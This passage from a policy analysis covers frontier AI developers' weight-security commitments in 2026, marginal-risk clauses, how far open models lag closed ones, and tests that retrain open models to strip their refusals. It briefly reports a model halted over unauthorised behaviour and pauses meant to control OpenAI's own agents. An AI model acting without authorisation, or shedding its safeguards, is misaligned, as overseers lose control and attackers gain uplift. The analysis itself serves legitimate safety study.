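The new policy was first seriously tested in November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR had studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had said in its prospectus that it might imminently meet the automated research threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company amended the prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models".

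A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling of the pace of progress whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. The weights that Anthropic most needs to protect may therefore belong to a model it has not yet trained.

This admission counts in favour of the rewrite. Under the 2025 policy, the nearest equivalent threshold required at least ASL-4 security, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to delay the finding. In 2026 it made the finding openly and did not have to build SL4. As a result, Anthropic now expects to hold models for which it recommends roughly SL4, but it has promised the public only ASL-3 or better for their weights.

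Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead probably did not apply. Anthropic may well have been about to develop such a model, but the promise applied only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same. It seems unlikely that it had such evidence, since no company's models have led for long.

Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei said on 30 November that no security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic itself judges whether that progress is sufficient.

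Anthropic was using the six-week delay in training its next model partly to improve security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring and was shifting well over 100 in that direction. It had also replaced some outside software with its own and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and it could reflect either thorough work or a long list of neglected problems. The restricted computing environments for the most sensitive weights are more clearly relevant to preventing theft.

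Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, so here too Anthropic does less voluntarily than it recommends for all developers.

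The delay weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping alone, but only for short stops. Amodei called six weeks significant in such a competitive market, and smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Building SL4 security would presumably take far longer. Amodei still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company with that view can accept a delay of weeks, but it is unlikely to wait years to protect its weights better.

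### OpenAI and the Critical rule

OpenAI kept the stricter rule in version 2 of its framework, which requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard.

The sequence below comes mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and the Axios report on the plan to rewrite the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls |
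| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, with its largest planned training run of this kind also on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI paused some work before version 2 of its framework clearly required it to. That requirement applies once a model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI has no rule that treats a model as having reached it when the company cannot rule that out. The pauses were partial and followed the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been at least as much about controlling OpenAI's own agents as about preventing theft.

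OpenAI rated Astra Critical at the beginning of September. From then on, it could continue development only if it had already specified a Critical standard. It had restarted its largest run four days before the rating, although that run may have been for a different model, and it began the release two days after the rating.

It is unclear whether OpenAI specified the Critical standard first. Version 2 does not contain one, and OpenAI was still preparing the replacement in August. OpenAI may have treated the stronger controls it had announced that month as the standard, which would be defensible because its High standard is also a list of controls. But OpenAI would then have chosen the standard when it already suspected that Astra needed it, and when a demanding standard would have delayed the release.

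If OpenAI did not treat the controls that way, it went ahead without meeting its own condition. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the standard it used, the date it adopted that standard and the attackers the standard was meant to stop. A company that writes a requirement after building the model has an incentive to choose one it can already meet. Anthropic faced the same suspicion when it narrowed the insider rule eight days before activating ASL-3.

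The safety reviews OpenAI described in its November post give it more chances to stop. They do not replace a Critical security standard, because the reviewers still need to know how much protection is enough.

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour by the model, KTVU reports. As with the August pauses, OpenAI has been more willing to stop over its models' possible behaviour than over the risk of theft.

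### When everyone relies on everyone else's weakness

A developer that cannot reach the required security level can also invoke a marginal-risk clause, arguing that its model adds little to a danger other developers have already created. Google's clause lets the company match the security other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI's clause, if it covers theft at all, requires the company to make a public announcement and maintain stronger protection than the developer that created the danger.

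Whether the argument is right depends on how thieves choose their targets. Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models. In this invented example, an attempt to steal the weights in a given year has a 10% chance of success with weak security and a 2% chance with strong security. In the middle column, a different thief attacks each developer. In the last column, a single thief attacks whichever developer has the weakest security.

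| Developers with strong security | Chance of at least one theft, four thieves | Chance of a theft, one thief who picks the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 10% |
| One | 29% | 10% |
| Two | 22% | 10% |
| Three | 15% | 10% |
| All four | 8% | 2% |

Contrary to the argument, a developer that improves its security while three others stay weak still achieves most of the possible benefit. The first of the four to improve reduces the risk that any developer's weights are stolen by about six percentage points, and the last reduces it by between seven and eight. The others' weakness removes nearly all of the benefit only when a theft elsewhere is almost certain. If each of the other three had a 60% chance of losing its weights, the same improvement would reduce the risk by only half a point.

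If a single thief picks the weakest target, each developer can truthfully say that improving its security alone would not reduce the risk. But if all four improve, the risk falls by four-fifths. A clause that requires each developer to consider only its own contribution therefore lets all of them stay weak. The real situation is probably between the two columns, because some states could attack several developers at once, while criminals look for an easy target.

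The two clauses deal with this problem differently. If all four developers had Google's exception, one developer with weak security would allow the other three to lower theirs to the same level.

OpenAI's condition prevents two developers from using each other to justify lowering their security, because each would have to be more protective than the other. But both could cite a third company with very poor security, and would then need to be only slightly more protective than that company. If OpenAI lowered its security under this condition, it would have to say so publicly, which would give a developer with Google's exception the evidence it needed to do the same.

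Anthropic makes the marginal risk argument harder to use. If it relies on the argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The last requirement at least addresses the cause of the problem, since regulation could make all the developers improve together. But a company could meet all of these requirements without protecting its weights any better.

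This circular dependence ends only where a developer must keep a minimum level of security regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic has set such a minimum by promising to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it is lower than the SL4 security Anthropic recommends for the models it expects to build next.

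## What protection buys when open models follow within months

A minimum level of security binds only the developers that accept it, and several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Anyone can download those weights and run the models without safeguards. If an open model matches a closed one within months, protecting the closed model's weights may keep its abilities from attackers only for those months.

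### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by four months on average. Epoch combines results from many standard tests into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and counted back to the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. This method favours open models, because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of Epoch's resampled results. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the gap would be six months.

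Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated network attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used only a few simulations. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured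 a gap of six to ten months.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives similar results. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking ability and one from December 2025 in overall ability, gaps of four and six months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer estimate of six to seven months for hacking, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened.

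The gap also depends on the task. In July, the two governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But when tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

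### What a few months are worth

Suppose an open model matches a frontier model five months after the frontier model's release. A thief who steals the frontier model on the day of its release can use it without safeguards five months before anyone can download a comparable one. Stealing it two months before release gives the thief seven months, and stealing it four months after release gives only one. Protecting the weights is therefore most valuable before release and does little to prevent misuse once an open model has caught up.

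An open model that follows within months reduces the expected harm from theft in the earlier calculation about precaution. There, security costing $200 million was worth buying because the theft of a dangerous model would do $50 billion of expected harm. If that harm built up evenly over five years, but an open model made the same harm possible after five months, the theft would be responsible for only a twelfth of it, or about $4.2 billion. The security would then prevent less than $40 million of expected harm.

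That calculation leaves out what defenders do with the time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use software with a flaw that a new model can exploit, and attackers break into every hospital that hasn't fixed it as soon as they get such a model. The table uses invented numbers to show how many break-ins a developer prevents by protecting its weights from release day until an open model arrives.

| Share of vulnerable hospitals that fix the flaw each month | Break-ins prevented, four-month gap | Break-ins prevented, seven-month gap |
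|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 344 | 522 |
| 30% | 760 | 918 |

If no hospital fixes the flaw before open models catch up, protecting the weights only delays the break-ins. AISI therefore describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

People disagree about how well defenders will use the months before open models catch up. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks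 for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

A delay of a few months probably helps defenders less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A hospital can install a software update in a day, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine takes much longer. Google cites the difficulty of building defences against some biological weapons as a reason to protect model weights.

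Theft also differs from open release because it may give the model to only one group. But a state that stole each new model would stay about five months ahead of anyone relying on open models as long as the thefts continued. In AI research, that lasting lead could matter more than five months of access to a single model.

### Reasons protection may last longer than the gap

None of these estimates measures how much a model helps with weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. Open models could lag further behind in biology, where a dangerous project involves long planning and practical laboratory skill.

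The public evidence gives limited support to this hope. In Epoch AI's data, an open model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scores 145.8, slightly above the 143.4 of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 two months earlier. The margins of error overlap, and the score measures general ability. When CAISI tested models on graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Open models therefore seem to have much of the necessary knowledge. Any large lag is more likely to be in carrying out long projects.

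Companies may also decide not to publish their most capable models. Meta, which had long published its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports, however, that Meta presented this as temporary. Governments might also restrict publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

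There is a good argument for strong security at the automated research threshold. A company with a model that could replace its research staff would have a strong commercial reason to keep it private. If nobody published such a model, outsiders might be able to get one only by building or stealing it, so protecting the weights could delay their access by years. SL4 takes a long time to build, so a developer has to start before it knows whether others will publish.

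One developer's security could also matter by leading others to copy it. Google considers its recommended security levels "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them. That is too pessimistic if theft is the only danger, since a company that improves its security removes one target even if others stay weak. But openly releasing a model has the same effect as guaranteeing its theft, and extra security elsewhere then does little to prevent misuse of the same abilities. To limit that misuse, companies that publish weights would also have to withhold them for models above an agreed threshold.

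### The safety claim for published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to show that the model stays below the capability threshold even after someone removes its refusal training, which costs little, and trains it further for harmful tasks. The developer also has to leave a margin for better training methods and tools that appear after release, because it can't withdraw the model.

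Testing an open model only as released is not enough. CAISI used only prompts to try to get dangerous help from GLM-5.2, and says its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Further training can also add abilities. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from later training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. Few attackers have Z.ai's skill and computing power, but a well-funded group could do some of the same work on published weights.

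OpenAI ran the first large test of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing and then worked on two areas:

- In biology, they rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating a threat, and let it browse the web.
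- In cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles in which it had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The retrained model did worse in both areas than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. In biology it might have been slightly more capable than existing open models, but not substantially so. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either area, and OpenAI published the original model's weights.

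This was a demanding test, because OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker. But it covered only the methods of 2025, and people can keep improving a published model for years. The margin may also have been small, because OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT agent, a more capable system, as High in biology only a few weeks earlier.

A developer can make this claim only for a model that stays below the threshold even without safeguards. OpenAI could not make it for a model it treats as High, because OpenAI has not ruled out that such a model is dangerous even before anyone retrains it. A company deciding whether to publish a frontier model therefore has to hold it back, weaken its dangerous abilities in a way that lasts, or argue that the benefits outweigh the risk.

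### What the developers of open models claimed in 2026

According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. AISI found that the model did about as well on short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity four months earlier. Anyone could therefore download a model with roughly the hacking ability for which OpenAI required its High security controls.

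Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. In August it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

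The two weeks gave defenders little time. If 10% of the vulnerable hospitals in the earlier example fixed their software each month, a two-week delay would prevent about 50 of 1,000 break-ins. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. The model card includes scores for coding and hacking but no test of hostile retraining.

Z.ai mainly argued that the model helps defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. This benefit could justify a release if defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, but it does not show that the model is below a dangerous threshold.

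Shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported that, in their tests, the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations.

Meta returned to open models in August with Muse Glimmer, a family designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). It also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 (Ars Technica, 2026, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*).

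That promise requires a different safety claim from the one Meta made in April. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant. For Muse Spark 1.2, Meta would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without the assistant's safeguards.

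### What Meta's and Google's frameworks allow

When a company publishes its weights, its release rules matter more than any security standard because they determine which weights become public. Meta's 2025 policy ruled out releasing a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack. Meta has since updated the policy and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it says defines threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds.

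Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* reports that a letter from Mark Zuckerberg in August gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models. This could restrain managers who want to publish quickly, but only if the board's criteria account for attackers retraining the models.

Google makes an exception for open releases when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and this exception also applies at its AI research thresholds. On paper, Google could therefore publish a model able to do the work of any of its AI research teams, even though it recommends SL4 for that model.

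Google's deployment rules make it harder to publish a dangerous model's weights. Before any external deployment, which presumably includes publishing the weights, Google has to judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For misuse, it may consider how likely someone is to get around or disable the safeguards. A model that reaches a critical capability level also needs a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. It would be hard to write one for a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone can easily remove.

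But Google may also use other public models to justify releasing its own, as with the marginal-risk clauses. Each open release could therefore make the next one easier to justify, and could weaken the protection of closed models with similar abilities.

Lower security is reasonable for an old model once an open model has matched all its abilities, including the most dangerous ones. It makes much less sense for a new or unreleased model, whose theft would give attackers the longest head start.
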